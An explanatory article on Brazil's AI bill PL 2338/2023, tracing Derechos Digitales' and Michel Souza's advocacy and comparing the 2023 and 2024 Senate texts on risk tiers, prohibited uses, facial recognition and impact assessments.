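# Michel Souza and Derechos Digitales on Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

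## Souza, Derechos Digitales and the origin of the bill

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill (*projeto de lei*) that would set general national rules for the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced it in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended text on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024), but the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, had not voted on it by mid-2026. The bill grew out of a draft by a commission of jurists that the Senate appointed in 2022. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, was among the organisations that advised the commission. Its director of public policy at the time was the Brazilian lawyer Michel Souza. The group asked for a law that would require anyone developing or deploying AI to protect fundamental rights.

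### Michel Souza

Souza also signs his work as Michel Roberto de Souza and Michel R. O. Souza. He earned his first degree, in law, at the State University of Maringá, a master's and a doctorate at the University of São Paulo, and another master's, in comparative law and economics, in Turin. In 2021 he was a lawyer at the Brazilian Institute of Consumer Defense (Idec), and by June 2022 he had moved to Derechos Digitales.

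While Souza was at Idec, he and Zanatta distinguished two objections to facial recognition in *The Problem of Automated Facial Recognition Technologies in Brazil* (2021). The "endemic bias" objection is that the systems misidentify Black and Asian faces more often than white ones, so police use deepens racial injustice. Better systems would in principle resolve this. The "endemic oppression" objection, which they took from the American scholars Evan Selinger and Woodrow Hartzog, is that people behave differently when they suspect they are being watched, which greater accuracy would not change. Someone who holds the bias objection can accept regulation or a pause, while the oppression objection leads to a ban. Souza and Zanatta found that the Brazilian debate still focused mostly on bias and abuse. They thought it might move towards a ban, although talk of a public security crisis was an obstacle.

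At Derechos Digitales, Souza wrote on international standards and on how governments make AI policy. The January 2022 column *Artificial intelligence 2021* (Derechos Digitales, 2022) has no byline, but a footnote in Derechos Digitales' submission to the Senate (2022) credits it to him. The column reviews the previous year's work on AI at the United Nations and concludes that ethical recommendations are a good start but no substitute for regulation. That April, *Artificial Intelligence and Participation in Latin America* (Hernández, Canales and de Souza, 2022) looked at public participation in the region's national AI strategies.

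On 25 May 2023 Souza spoke at a UN session on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that governments were then preparing. In his statement, *Global Digital Compact Deep Dive* (de Souza, 2023), he called for regulation "to strengthen the coercive capacity needed to address concrete violations". The sentence matches one in Derechos Digitales' Brazilian submission almost word for word, so he put his own name to at least this part of the argument. He did not mention PL 2338/2023, which Pacheco had introduced that month, and does not appear to have published any signed commentary on it since.

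Souza seems to have later taken a post at the UN Human Rights Office. *Michel Roberto Oliveira de Souza*, a June 2026 biographical note from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU), lists a human rights officer of that name who works on digital technology. Derechos Digitales does not appear in the note, but the officer's degrees from São Paulo and Turin match Souza's.

### Derechos Digitales

Derechos Digitales is a non-profit organisation founded in 2005 and based in Santiago, Chile. It does research and lobbies governments, companies and international bodies across Latin America. Its *Contribution to the United Nations General Assembly (UNGA) upcoming updates* (2025) describes the organisation's mission as "the defense, promotion, and development of fundamental rights in digital environments". Before it turned to the Brazilian Senate, it contributed to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics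 of AI, which 193 countries adopted in November 2021, and sat on a World Health Organization expert committee on AI and health.

Derechos Digitales based its case in Brasília on fieldwork as well as international standards. Since 2021 it had run a project on automated systems in Latin American public administration, which had produced six case studies by June 2022. Two were about Brazil, one on the national employment service and the other on the emergency aid that the federal government paid during the Covid-19 pandemic.

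### PL 21/2020 and the commission of jurists

Brazil already had laws that applied to AI systems, including its data protection law and consumer code. Idec had used consumer law against the operator of a São Paulo metro line for collecting passengers' biometric data for advertising without their informed consent. The company had to pay a R$500,000 fine. A new AI law could add to this protection or, if loosely drafted, weaken it.

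Critics thought that PL 21/2020 would weaken it. The Chamber of Deputies passed this short bill in September 2021 under an urgency procedure and, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil*, without public hearings. The bill made regulation of AI the exception, left each sector's regulator to deal with AI in its own field, and placed no specific obligations or sanctions on the companies that build or use it. *Brazilian Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), another submission to the commission, from the Brazilian research institute IRIS, singled out the clause on bias, which recommended that developers "seek to identify and mitigate" unlawful biases but set no consequences if they did not.

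The commission's chair, the judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, thought the critics had a point. Senado Federal's *Ata da 7ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the official minutes, records that at a seminar on 9 June 2022 he described the Chamber's text as a set of vague principles without criteria for applying them to actual cases. He noted that the deputies had borrowed the idea of grading rules by risk from the European Union's proposed AI law but had left out its prohibitions. He said the liability rule was perhaps the most disputed part. It made compensation depend on fault, so a person harmed by an AI system would have to show that somebody was to blame.

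The Senate therefore put PL 21/2020 aside and asked a commission of legal experts to draft a *substitutivo*, a text to replace that bill and two others under discussion, from 2019 and 2021. The law professor Laura Schertel Mendes served as rapporteur. The commission held more than twenty hours of public hearings and accepted written submissions, which made it much more open than the Chamber had been. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice noted, in an account that draws on an interview with commission member Mariana Valente, that civil society groups nonetheless criticised the commission's lack of racial and regional diversity.

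Jamila Venturini, the Brazilian journalist who co-directs Derechos Digitales, spoke at the hearing on bias and discrimination on 12 May 2022. Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022) gives her statement in full. One of her two main cases was Alerta Niñez, a Chilean system that predicts which children are at risk of having their rights violated. It draws on records of families in social programmes, so it includes few rich families and directs the state's attention to groups that it already watches closely. The other was Brazil's emergency aid, where an algorithm decided who received the money, with no human review or administrative appeal. People whom it wrongly refused had to go to court, and there were so many of them that they overloaded the judicial system. Venturini also warned the commission that a narrow definition of AI would miss some of the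 systems her organisation had studied, which involve no machine learning but are just as opaque to the people they affect.

María Paz Canales, a Chilean lawyer who had led Derechos Digitales until 2021 and was by then its global policy adviser, addressed the international seminar on 9 June. The minutes record her talk only in an interpreter's Portuguese, so the wording is unreliable, but her main points are clear enough. She told the commission that codes of AI ethics differ too much from place to place to guide a legislator. She also said that a country should adopt AI where there is evidence that it benefits people, and not treat its spread as a goal in itself.

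Venturini emailed the written submission to the commission a day later, on 10 June 2022, and copied Souza. The covering message lists both of them as contacts. The twelve-page document is an institutional text with no named author. It is unknown how much of it Souza drafted.

### The argument of the submission

Derechos Digitales argued that because data protection and consumer law already apply to AI, a special statute is worth having only if it sufficiently guarantees people's fundamental rights. In the organisation's view, the bills before the Senate did not, because they listed principles but left out specific duties and procedures for reducing risk. Ethics alone cannot balance rights and economic development. When an AI system causes harm, someone needs the power to compel a remedy, and principles do not provide that power unless the law also imposes duties.

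The Derechos Digitales column of January 2022 gives another reason. An ethical assessment may weigh benefits against harms, so a large enough benefit can outweigh a grave harm to a few people. A human rights approach rules out some harms from the start, however large the benefit. Adding penalties to an ethics code would answer the complaint about enforcement, but the code would still fall short if it let officials sacrifice one person's rights for another's convenience.

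The submission leaves some room for general principles where a legislature cannot regulate every application. But Derechos Digitales objected to leaving out uses that were already in dispute, above all facial recognition by the police, because a general law that does not mention them may lend them legitimacy. It proposed that the commission either write a general law that expressly excluded such systems from its scope or set specific limits and guarantees for each use. It said the commission would need more members, more time and new consultations if it took on public security.

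Derechos Digitales also found the language of the bills unbalanced, "even excessive", in favour of economic interests. It conceded that concern for the economy was legitimate in a country in deep economic crisis that relies largely on exporting primary products. But it pointed to Article 170 of the Constitution, under which the purpose of the economic order is to secure a dignified existence for everyone, in accordance with social justice. The article also requires respect for consumers and the environment and the reduction of regional and social inequality. The organisation reasoned that the state therefore cannot promote a technology at the expense of the people the economy should serve, and that the new text should make the protection of fundamental rights an express condition of developing and deploying AI.

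Article 170 supports this less firmly than Derechos Digitales suggests in its submission. The article also founds the economic order on free enterprise and lists private property and free competition among its principles, none of which Derechos Digitales quoted, so a defender of PL 21/2020 could cite it too. But it does rule out treating growth as an end in itself, and that is enough to require supporters of a bill that promotes AI and protects nobody in particular to justify it.

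Latin American governments already promote AI by buying, building and subsidising it, often through direct deals with companies and without an open tender. Derechos Digitales wanted all such support to depend on a prior study of the system's effects on human rights, with monitoring and published reports afterwards. The condition is most workable when applied to public money, because a government can attach terms to its own contracts and grants without having to police the whole market.

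The commission knew the case against early regulation well. Cueva set it out on 9 June: AI was still at an early stage, nobody knew what forms it would take, and state intervention might stifle innovation before the benefits arrived. PL 21/2020 reflected the same reasoning. It did not fix in advance which uses were high-risk, on the view that sectoral rules could better keep pace with the technology. Cueva also gave the standard reply, that without a legal framework companies are uncertain about their liability, which discourages investment.

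Derechos Digitales answered that true technological innovation improves people's living conditions while they enjoy their human rights in full. This definition does little to settle the worry that early rules will also deter inventions that would have improved lives, and the submission does not estimate how large that effect would be. The emergency aid case supports its argument better. The programme delivered money to a large part of the population at a critical moment, as Derechos Digitales acknowledged. But it also shut out people who lacked documents or internet access, or whose records were out of date, and it left the courts to correct those errors. The government could have provided an administrative appeal without abandoning the programme. Safeguards of that sort seem to create little conflict between rights and innovation, though the conflict may be larger for a start-up facing a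 long compliance process than for a ministry.

### Rights-based and risk-based regulation

The commission considered two approaches to an AI law. Risk-based regulation, as in the European Union's AI Act, sets stricter rules for systems that could do more harm. Rights-based regulation starts from the rights people have, whatever the system's risk level.

For example, a purely risk-based law would barely regulate a shop's chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, because it can do little damage. A rights-based law might still entitle the customer to know that a machine is replying, because people hold that right regardless of how much harm the system could do. The two approaches lead to largely the same result for an algorithm that decides on emergency aid, since the stakes are high and the applicant's rights are plainly involved.

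The commission's draft combined universal rights with risk-based regulation. It gave everyone a minimum set of rights against any AI system and placed further duties on those who supply or use the more dangerous ones, up to outright prohibition. The commission took the graded obligations from the European model and added the rights in keeping with a Brazilian habit of building regulation around individual and collective rights. Derechos Digitales had asked for both elements in its submission. It demanded objective duties to prevent and reduce risk, and it wanted them to serve rights that would apply regardless of a system's risk score.

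### From the draft to PL 2338/2023

The commission delivered its final report in December 2022, and Pacheco's bill of May 2023 reproduced the commission's draft. The first article of *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023* (Pacheco, 2023) says the law aims to protect fundamental rights and ensure safe and reliable systems. The submission's reasoning implies that the value of such aims depends on the enforceable duties that follow them.

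Because Pacheco filed the draft as a new bill in the Senate, the senators decide on any amendments the Chamber makes. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, a bill that passes one house of Congress goes to the other for review. If the reviewing house approves it unchanged, the president signs or vetoes it. If the reviewing house rejects it, the bill fails. If the reviewing house amends it, the bill returns to the house where it began, which decides on the amendments before the president receives the text. PL 21/2020 had begun in the Chamber, so the deputies could have rejected a Senate rewrite of it and kept their own text. They can still reject PL 2338/2023 entirely.

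In August 2023 the Senate formed a temporary committee on AI, known as the CTIA. According to Senado Federal's *6ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), the committee had 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report. It took until December 2024, and the text it sent to the floor differed from the one Pacheco had introduced.

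## Risk levels and prohibited systems

PL 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by how much harm they could do. It bans uses that pose an excessive risk, allows high-risk uses under extra duties, and applies lighter general rules to everything else. The 2023 original and the 2024 Senate text share this structure. They differ on whether anyone has to classify systems, what belongs at each level, and when the police may use facial recognition in public.

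AGORA's online archive of AI laws includes an unofficial English translation of the 2023 original, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023). Senator Eduardo Gomes, rapporteur of the temporary committee, proposed a nearly final draft of the 2024 text in *Complementação de Voto*, a supplementary report of 28 November 2024. He revised it the following week, and the committee approved it on 5 December. According to the official record of Pacheco's bill, the full Senate then adopted the committee's text with one change of wording, in Article 44, which is not one of the articles on risk.

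### The preliminary assessment

Article 13 of the original 2023 bill requires the provider, meaning whoever develops an AI system to sell it or to use it in their own service, to assess every system and assign it a risk level before release. The provider must keep a record of the assessment even if it finds that the system is not high-risk. The regulator can notify the provider and change the risk level, and it can order an algorithmic impact assessment to help it decide. A provider whose system is reclassified as high-risk takes on all the duties of that level. It may also face penalties if its first assessment was fraudulent, incomplete or untruthful.

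The assessment is optional in the November draft. Under Article 12, developers, distributors and deployers "may" carry one out. Doing so counts as good practice and can give a company priority when it applies to have its system certified. Sectoral regulators can simplify or waive the assessment.

Gomes's reasons for this do not fit together well. In the same report, he rejected an amendment that would have deleted the preliminary assessment, because the assessment was important for sorting systems by risk. But he partly accepted another amendment, mostly about health care, by making the assessment voluntary. In the transcript of the committee's last session, Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he defends the looser rules as a way to respect and encourage economic freedom.

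A company that skips the assessment must still meet any high-risk duties, since these depend on what the system is used for. But there may be no record of how the company classified the system, or whether it considered the question at all. The regulator can still demand an assessment or, after hearing the company's defence, reclassify the system, but only if it knows the system exists. The November draft also requires public bodies to publish their preliminary assessments of high-risk systems and developers to share theirs with regulators, even though it doesn't require anyone to make these assessments.

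### Prohibited uses

| Use | 2023 original | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Ban on subliminal techniques that aim at or result in harmful behaviour | Ban on systems whose purpose is to induce harmful behaviour, by any technique |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities to induce harmful behaviour | Ban where the target is a specific group, such as children or disabled people | Ban for any person or group, whether the harm is the aim or only the effect |
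| Universal social scoring by the state | Ban if "illegitimately or disproportionately" done | Same |
| Assessing the risk that a person will offend, from personality or past behaviour | High risk | Ban |
| Autonomous weapons | No provision | Ban |
| Systems that enable the production or spread of child sexual abuse material | No provision | Ban |
| Live remote biometric identification in public places | Legal for public security under strict conditions | Ban with four exceptions |

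The later list is longer and covers the development of a system as well as its use. Developers must also take steps to stop others from using their systems for banned purposes. The new ban on autonomous weapons would bind the police and private security firms but not the armed forces, because the draft does not apply to systems built and used solely for national defence. In May 2024, the Rights on the Net Coalition (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, 2024), an alliance of Brazilian academic and civil society organisations, had complained with partner groups that an earlier draft was "surprisingly permissive" about such weapons.

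Within a week, Gomes narrowed the ban on AI systems linked to child abuse material. The November draft covered any system that makes such material possible, whatever its developer intended. Read literally, that could outlaw a general image generator because somebody might misuse it. The December version bans a system only if its purpose is to produce or spread the material.

The scope of the ban on predicting crime is also unclear. The November draft forbids systems that use someone's traits or past conduct to estimate how likely they are to offend. Yet its list of high-risk uses, which are legal, still includes investigations in which administrative authorities use profiling to predict an offence. A regulator or a court would have to distinguish the banned uses from the legal ones.

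Under the original 2023 bill, the regulator could add new cases to both the excessive-risk and high-risk lists after a public consultation. The November draft gives regulators this power only for high-risk systems, so a new ban would need a new law. Requiring a law is defensible for the bill's most severe measure, but it would make the list of bans slow to change.

### The high-risk list

Article 17 of the original 2023 bill lists fourteen high-risk uses, including hiring and managing workers, deciding who gets essential services or social benefits, dispatching emergency services, helping judges apply the law, medical applications, border control and several kinds of police work. The algorithm that denied people emergency aid during the pandemic would be high-risk under both this list and the later one.

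Under the original bill, a system is high-risk if its purpose is listed. Under the November draft, the classification also depends on how likely and severe the harm would be, and it excludes systems that only perform a narrow procedural task or don't influence the outcome. A program that ranks applicants for a benefit would therefore be high-risk, but one that only converts their forms into text probably would not.

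The draft also drops credit scoring from the list and narrows several other entries. The original lists all biometric identification systems, but the draft keeps only those that recognise emotions. It covers educational systems that decide admissions or academic progress or monitor students, except when the monitoring is purely for security. It covers medical systems only where they pose a relevant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity. Civil society groups had anticipated some of these changes, and in their joint proposals of May 2024 they asked the committee to restore part of the 2023 list.

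The committee's drafts added social media algorithms to the high-risk list, which had not included them in the original 2023 bill. The November draft covered the large-scale, automated recommendation of content by internet companies seeking to maximise users' time and engagement, where this could seriously endanger freedom of expression, access to information or other fundamental rights. Gomes deleted the entry just before the vote, in a second *Complementação de Voto* on 3 December, in response to amendments from three senators. He argued that the entry was too generic, that its imprecision could harm important sectors, and that nobody should be able to use the law against freedom of expression.

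At that point he still planned to let regulators add new high-risk uses on the grounds of risks to free expression, democracy and the integrity of information, citing work at the UN, UNESCO and the G20. Two days later he removed those grounds as well, the Senado Federal transcript shows. He also accepted an amendment he had rejected on 3 December, under which only a specific law could regulate matters such as the use of AI to moderate or recommend content. Deleting recommendation systems from the high-risk list would not by itself have stopped regulators from putting them back, but the other two changes made that much harder.

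Gomes had a point about imprecision, since almost every large platform tries to hold its users' attention. He had a weaker reason for rejecting a separate amendment that would have made large-scale content distribution high-risk where it affects minors. He argued that the bill already protected minors by banning systems for producing abuse material, but that ban doesn't cover what recommendation systems show children.

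The 2024 text leaves the list of high-risk uses open. Sectoral authorities can specify which uses in their own fields are high-risk, after public participation and a regulatory impact study. A company that disagrees with a classification can petition them with its preliminary assessment.

The November draft requires the deployer of a high-risk system to document how the system works, test its reliability, check its results for unlawful discrimination and record how far humans supervised it. The developer must keep records, run safety tests and give the deployer the information it needs. Both must take measures against bias where their part in the system creates the risk, and both must arrange an algorithmic impact assessment. The draft sets a standard of "reasonable efforts", and sectoral authorities can relax or waive some of the duties. Public bodies must also log who used the system and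 why, and must stop using it if they cannot remove or substantially reduce the risks that the impact assessment identifies.

### Biometric identification in public places

Remote biometric identification recognises people at a distance by their physical or behavioural characteristics, usually their faces. Under Article 15 of the original 2023 bill, the police could not use it continuously for public security in places open to the public until Congress passed a federal law specifically allowing it. That law would have to require an officer to review a match before taking any action against the person. A judge would also have to authorise the use in connection with an individual criminal prosecution, and the police would have to be pursuing a crime with a maximum sentence of more than two years, searching for a crime victim or missing person, or dealing with someone caught in the act.

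The November draft starts from a ban that applies to private companies as well as the police, then lists four exceptions:

- **Criminal evidence.** A judge must give reasoned authorisation in advance. There must be reasonable signs that the person took part in the offence and no other way to obtain the evidence, and the offence must not belong to the least serious category in Brazilian law.
- **Searches and emergencies.** These cover victims of crime, missing people and any serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety.
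- **Crimes in the act.** The crime must carry more than two years in prison, and the police must inform a judge immediately.
- **Fugitives and court orders.** The police may recapture escaped defendants, carry out arrest warrants and enforce restrictive measures that a court has ordered.

Every use must also be proportionate, strictly necessary to the public interest and subject to judicial control, and the responsible official must review the match. The draft no longer specifies that the review must come before any action. None of the main changes Gomes announced in December concerned these exceptions.

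The November draft fixes two problems in the original. A missing child may have no connection to any prosecution, and the police can hardly wait for a judge while a crime is in progress. But the draft also drops the requirement for a separate law and requires a judge's advance permission only for criminal evidence. It adds a very wide exception for arrest warrants. There are always outstanding warrants, so the police could cite them to keep cameras running all the time. And because the ban applies only to identification "in real time", it does not cover searches of recorded footage.

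### A wrong match at a stadium

In April 2024, Brazilian media reported that a facial recognition system at a stadium in the north-eastern state of Sergipe had misidentified a fan. To see how each version of the bill would treat such a case, suppose the police run the cameras and compare everyone in the crowd with photographs of people wanted on arrest warrants.

Even a fairly accurate system is likely to make errors. If it wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about fifteen false alerts in a crowd of 15,000. If two wanted people are also there and the system finds both, fifteen of the seventeen people it flags have done nothing to justify being stopped.

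The original 2023 bill would forbid police from using cameras to search for any fan with an outstanding warrant as long as there was no specific federal law on such use. Even with that law, a judge would have to authorise the cameras in connection with an individual prosecution, so a general search would not qualify. If police had permission to look for a particular suspect, an officer would still have to check the match before approaching the fan.

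The November draft would probably permit the same operation under the exception for arrest warrants. The fan has no warrant against him, but the exception depends on why the police are using the system, and a wrong match does not make the search illegal. The police would need an impact assessment beforehand and would have to show that scanning the crowd was strictly necessary. An officer would have to review the match, but could arguably do so after pulling the fan out of the stands and asking for his documents.

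Human review may not help much. When Gomes refused to take supervised court systems off the high-risk list, he pointed out that human operators may rely too heavily on an AI system's results. An officer checking alerts at a noisy stadium gate while a queue builds up seems at least as likely to do so.

If the club instead runs the cameras to keep out people on its own blacklist, Article 15 of the original bill does not apply, because it covers only public security. The club could use the system, subject to the high-risk duties. The November draft would ban this use because a private blacklist fits none of the exceptions. The draft therefore restricts private users more than the original does, and the police less.

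### The exceptions and the demand for a full ban

The search for missing children is the strongest argument for the exceptions. Time matters, the child would presumably want to be found, and a camera at a bus station may record a child whom officers miss. It is also reasonable to argue for using the technology to find people wanted for serious crimes, especially when a judge has already ordered their arrest. A full ban would give up these benefits even if the systems became almost perfectly accurate.

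In the Chamber, the bill's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, has called the Senate text "too restrictive" and said that limits on facial recognition would affect public security, according to Transparência Brasil's *Position on PL 2338/2020 and biometric identification systems (facial recognition)*. In the Senate, Mecias de Jesus had proposed deleting the ban. Gomes refused, arguing that errors in remote identification fall mainly on already marginalised groups.

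Supporters of a full ban take that argument further. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) argues that every false positive violates somebody's presumption of innocence, freedom of movement and dignity. It also argues that the exceptions defeat the purpose of the ban because they legalise much of what the police already do. Transparência Brasil says the exceptions cover every current use in public security and criminal prosecution.

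Coalizão Direitos na Rede also objects that the bill leaves the permitted uses in a "limbo", without a risk level or governance rules. This is partly right. The November draft requires an impact assessment before a public body uses biometric identification, so the police would still have some duties. But it also took biometric identification in general off the high-risk list, and does not explain which of the other high-risk duties apply to a use that is legal only as an exception to a ban.

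The disagreement follows the distinction between bias and oppression in Souza and Zanatta's 2021 paper. The Sergipe case supports the bias objection, since a better system might not have stopped that fan. The oppression objection is to the search itself. Cameras have to scan everyone who passes to find one missing person, so even an exception with a narrow purpose puts the whole crowd under observation. People who accept this objection have little reason to accept any of the four exceptions, but they still have to explain why finding a missing child should not outweigh it.

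In its 2022 submission to the commission of jurists, Derechos Digitales drew on both objections. It cited the paper on Brazil's growing use of facial recognition without proper public debate or specific rules. It also quoted Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, on how remote biometric recognition harms people's ability to live unobserved. On predictive policing, it pointed to evidence that biased systems can deprive innocent people of their freedom, and noted that some countries were considering a ban or severe controls.

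The original 2023 bill's approach to facial recognition fell between Derechos Digitales' two options, exclusion and specific limits. It set some limits and left the rest to a later law. This was close to what the organisation wanted, because Congress would have had to debate police use separately before it could begin. The 2024 Senate text also sets limits, and its ban on predicting who will offend is stronger than anything in the original. But its rules on facial recognition lend legitimacy to a disputed practice, which is roughly what the submission had warned against.

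Derechos Digitales had wanted any new consultation on public security rules to cover the rules' actual wording. After Gomes published a draft, the temporary committee held further hearings, including three in July 2024. The last hearing, in September, was about self-regulation and good practice.

Congress may still address biometric identification in a separate law. *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), a bill from the Chamber, would set general rules for the use of facial recognition by public bodies and operators of essential public services. On 1 September 2026, it was awaiting referral in the Senate.

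## Impact assessments and the rights of affected people

PL 2338/2023 requires those who develop or use a high-risk AI system to conduct an algorithmic impact assessment of its effects on people's rights. It also gives affected people rights, such as the right to ask why a system refused them something. An attempt to delete both parts failed in December 2023, but the Senate committee loosened them the following year.

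### How the assessment works

The original 2023 bill requires an impact assessment when the preliminary assessment finds a system to be high-risk. The provider and the operator, the organisation that uses the system, are responsible for the impact assessment, and the regulator must receive the finished study. Assessors need technical, scientific and legal knowledge and "functional independence", a term the bill doesn't define. The regulator decides when an outside team must conduct or audit the assessment.

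In AGORA's translation, the impact assessment has four stages: preparation, "risk cognition" (identifying the risks), mitigation and monitoring. The bill lists what the assessment must record but does not describe each stage. The team must set out the system's benefits and its known and foreseeable risks, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be and how many people it could affect. The team must also explain the system's logic and report the tests performed, especially those for discrimination. It must record the steps taken to reduce the risks and justify any risk that remains. If the harm could be hard to reverse, the team must consider even incomplete or speculative evidence.

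The impact assessment continues for as long as the system is in use, and the regulator sets how often to update it. Every update must include some consultation with interested parties. For the first assessment, the regulator "may" require the participation of affected groups but doesn't have to. Public bodies must hold a consultation and hearings before they use a high-risk system, but the bill guarantees consultation for people affected by a private system only once it is running.

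The conclusions of an impact assessment are public, except for industrial and commercial secrets, and go into an open database of high-risk systems. They must cover at least the system's purpose and context, the remaining risk, the measures against it and any participation by affected groups. A reader might learn that a benefits system wrongly refuses some applicants, but not how much weight it gives to an old employment record.

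The November 2024 draft by Gomes keeps the outline but removes much of the detail. The assessment must still come before release, and the developer or deployer must update it at least when the system changes significantly. But it only has to cover the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, the measures taken and how well they work. The draft drops the four stages, the independence requirement and the rule on incomplete evidence. Regulators set the remaining requirements, and sectoral authorities can relax the duty. They also decide when public participation is necessary, which will happen "a posteriori" (after the fact), according to Gomes's summary of the changes.

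The draft is also unclear about whether a ministry must assess the impact of systems it builds for itself. It places the duty to do an assessment on a developer or deployer that puts a system on the market. This includes offering a system to users free of charge, so the duty probably covers a ministry's benefits website. However, the article on public bodies expressly requires an assessment only for biometric identification.

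When Gomes rejected an amendment on what public bodies must disclose about high-risk systems, he said that very prescriptive rules would date quickly and that he preferred an approach based more on principles. Derechos Digitales had criticised the earlier bills for taking much the same approach. Unlike those bills, the draft imposes duties, but how demanding they are will depend on regulations not yet written. Data Privacy Brasil, a research organisation, asked the deputies in its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) to put the procedure into the law itself rather than leave it to the sectoral authorities.

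### Which rights apply to which systems

| Right | 2023 original | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the use of AI | Any system | Any system, except those solely for cybersecurity and cyberdefence |
| Explanation of a result | Any system | High-risk systems only |
| Contesting a result | Any system, if the result has relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person | High-risk systems only |
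| Human review | Same condition as for contesting, unless review is proven impossible | High-risk systems only, depending on context, risk and the state of the art |
| Non-discrimination and correction of bias | Any system | Any system |
| Privacy and data protection | Any system | Any system |

The text the Senate passed keeps the draft's division between rights for everyone and rights for people affected by high-risk systems, according to a presentation published by the Câmara dos Deputados, the lower house.

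The right to contest a decision depends on the decision's effect on the person in the original, but on the type of system in the draft. Someone refused a loan because of an automated credit score could demand an explanation and a human review under the original. Under the draft they probably could not, because credit scoring is no longer on the high-risk list, and they would have to rely on data protection and consumer law. Gomes argued that dropping "relevant legal effects" as a test gives more legal certainty. A company can check a list more easily than it can predict how each result will affect somebody, but a person seriously harmed by an unlisted system loses the bill's main remedies.

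The draft also weakens people's rights. The original entitles them to know, before they use a system, what it decides, who operates it, what part humans play and what kinds of personal data it uses. An explanation must include the main factors, the data and its source, and how to contest the result. It is due within fifteen days, extendable once by another fifteen. The draft requires "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information within a reasonable time, subject to trade secrecy.

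Both versions have a rule on clarity for vulnerable groups, such as children and disabled people, but it covers only systems intended for them. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025) wants the rule to cover every system that affects these groups. For instance, an elderly person may only be able to apply for benefits through an online form meant for the general public.

The right to non-discrimination covers every system in both versions, but the draft changes the definition of indirect discrimination. For example, a benefits system might reject every applicant whose address it can't match to a postal database. This rule looks neutral but would mostly exclude people in informal settlements. The original treats it as discrimination unless it has a reasonable and legitimate justification, while the draft does so only if the rule is abusive or unlawful. That seems to leave the residents with more to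 prove.

Senators Humberto Costa and Rogério Carvalho proposed expressly guaranteeing human review for workers disciplined or dismissed through an automated decision. Gomes rejected the proposal in December 2024, saying that the bill already offered minimum guarantees and that the government should develop the subject further. Because decisions to end employment are high-risk, a dismissed worker could still ask for a review under the general rule, but might already have lost the job by then.

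Another bill may give consumers back some of what the draft took away. In June 2026, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a text on the rights of AI consumers that includes human review of automated decisions and audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026).

### The assessment Derechos Digitales asked for

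In its 2022 submission, Derechos Digitales asked for a human rights impact assessment broader than the study in either version of the bill. The assessment would run from the project's conception through the system's entire life. It would cover economic, social, cultural and environmental rights, including effects on poverty and inequality, and would need people from several disciplines. The organisation cited UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights in support.

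The assessment would be compulsory at least for state-supported projects, with incentives for others to do one. Derechos Digitales also wanted government uses of AI to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. The necessity test matters because a team trying to make a system safer may never ask whether the government needs it. The organisation complained that Latin American governments often adopt such systems with no assurance that anyone has considered a less harmful option.

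The submission asks for affected groups to take part in person as well as online, especially those whom governments have historically left out of decisions about technology. Online consultation alone would be a poor way to identify people whom an online benefits system excludes. The demand is the organisation's, but the submission supports it by citing a 2022 report that Souza co-wrote on participation in national AI strategies.

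| Demand in 2022 | 2023 original | November 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Study from the design stage onward | **Met** for high-risk systems | **Partly met**: required before release, but the law exempts most earlier research and development |
| Compulsory for projects the state supports | **Partly met**: only if the system is high-risk | **Partly met**: same limit, and regulators can relax the duty |
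| Coverage of social and economic rights | **Partly met**: covers rights in general and stresses discrimination | **Partly met**: covers fundamental rights, without naming social or economic effects |
| Participation by affected groups, including in person | **Partly met**: consultation on updates and hearings on public systems | **Unmet**: regulators decide when to require it |
| Published results | **Partly met**: conclusions only, with minimum contents | **Partly met**: conclusions only, with contents left to regulation |
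| Explanations for the public | **Met** | **Partly met**: high-risk systems only |
| No trade-secret barrier to audits or understanding | **Partly met**: no express secrecy limit on a person's right to an explanation | **Unmet**: secrecy limits explanations too |
| Collective legal action | **Met** | **Met** |

The second row matters most for public spending because, under both versions, a government could subsidise, fund or buy an AI system without an impact assessment if the system was not high-risk.

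Some Brazilian groups supported the demand for a study from the design stage. Coalizão Direitos na Rede argued in its *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei n° 2338/2023* (2023) that without transparency and diversity from conception, AI systems would perpetuate and worsen structural discrimination. The original addresses part of this concern by requiring developers of high-risk systems to form an inclusive team, but the draft drops that requirement.

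### Two cases behind the demands

Derechos Digitales used two systems to show why these procedures matter. The first was Brazil's emergency aid of 2020 and 2021. The study behind this case identified four forms of exclusion: missing documents, lack of digital access, faulty records and difficulty in getting to court. Because people could not appeal within the government, they might have had to sue over a mistake that an official could have corrected in minutes. Mariana Valente, one of the study's four authors, also sat on the commission of jurists.

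The second was Alerta Niñez, the Chilean child-risk score, which Matías Valderrama studied for Derechos Digitales in 2021. Derechos Digitales argued that the data comes mainly from families in social programmes, so the results lead to discriminatory state action against women, Indigenous people and Black people, who are among the main users of such programmes in Latin America.

A defender could reply that it is sensible to look first at families in social programmes because they may need more help. That is a fair point if a high score leads to an offer of support, but a much weaker one if the score leads to closer surveillance of the parents, or if officials assume that a child without a score is safe.

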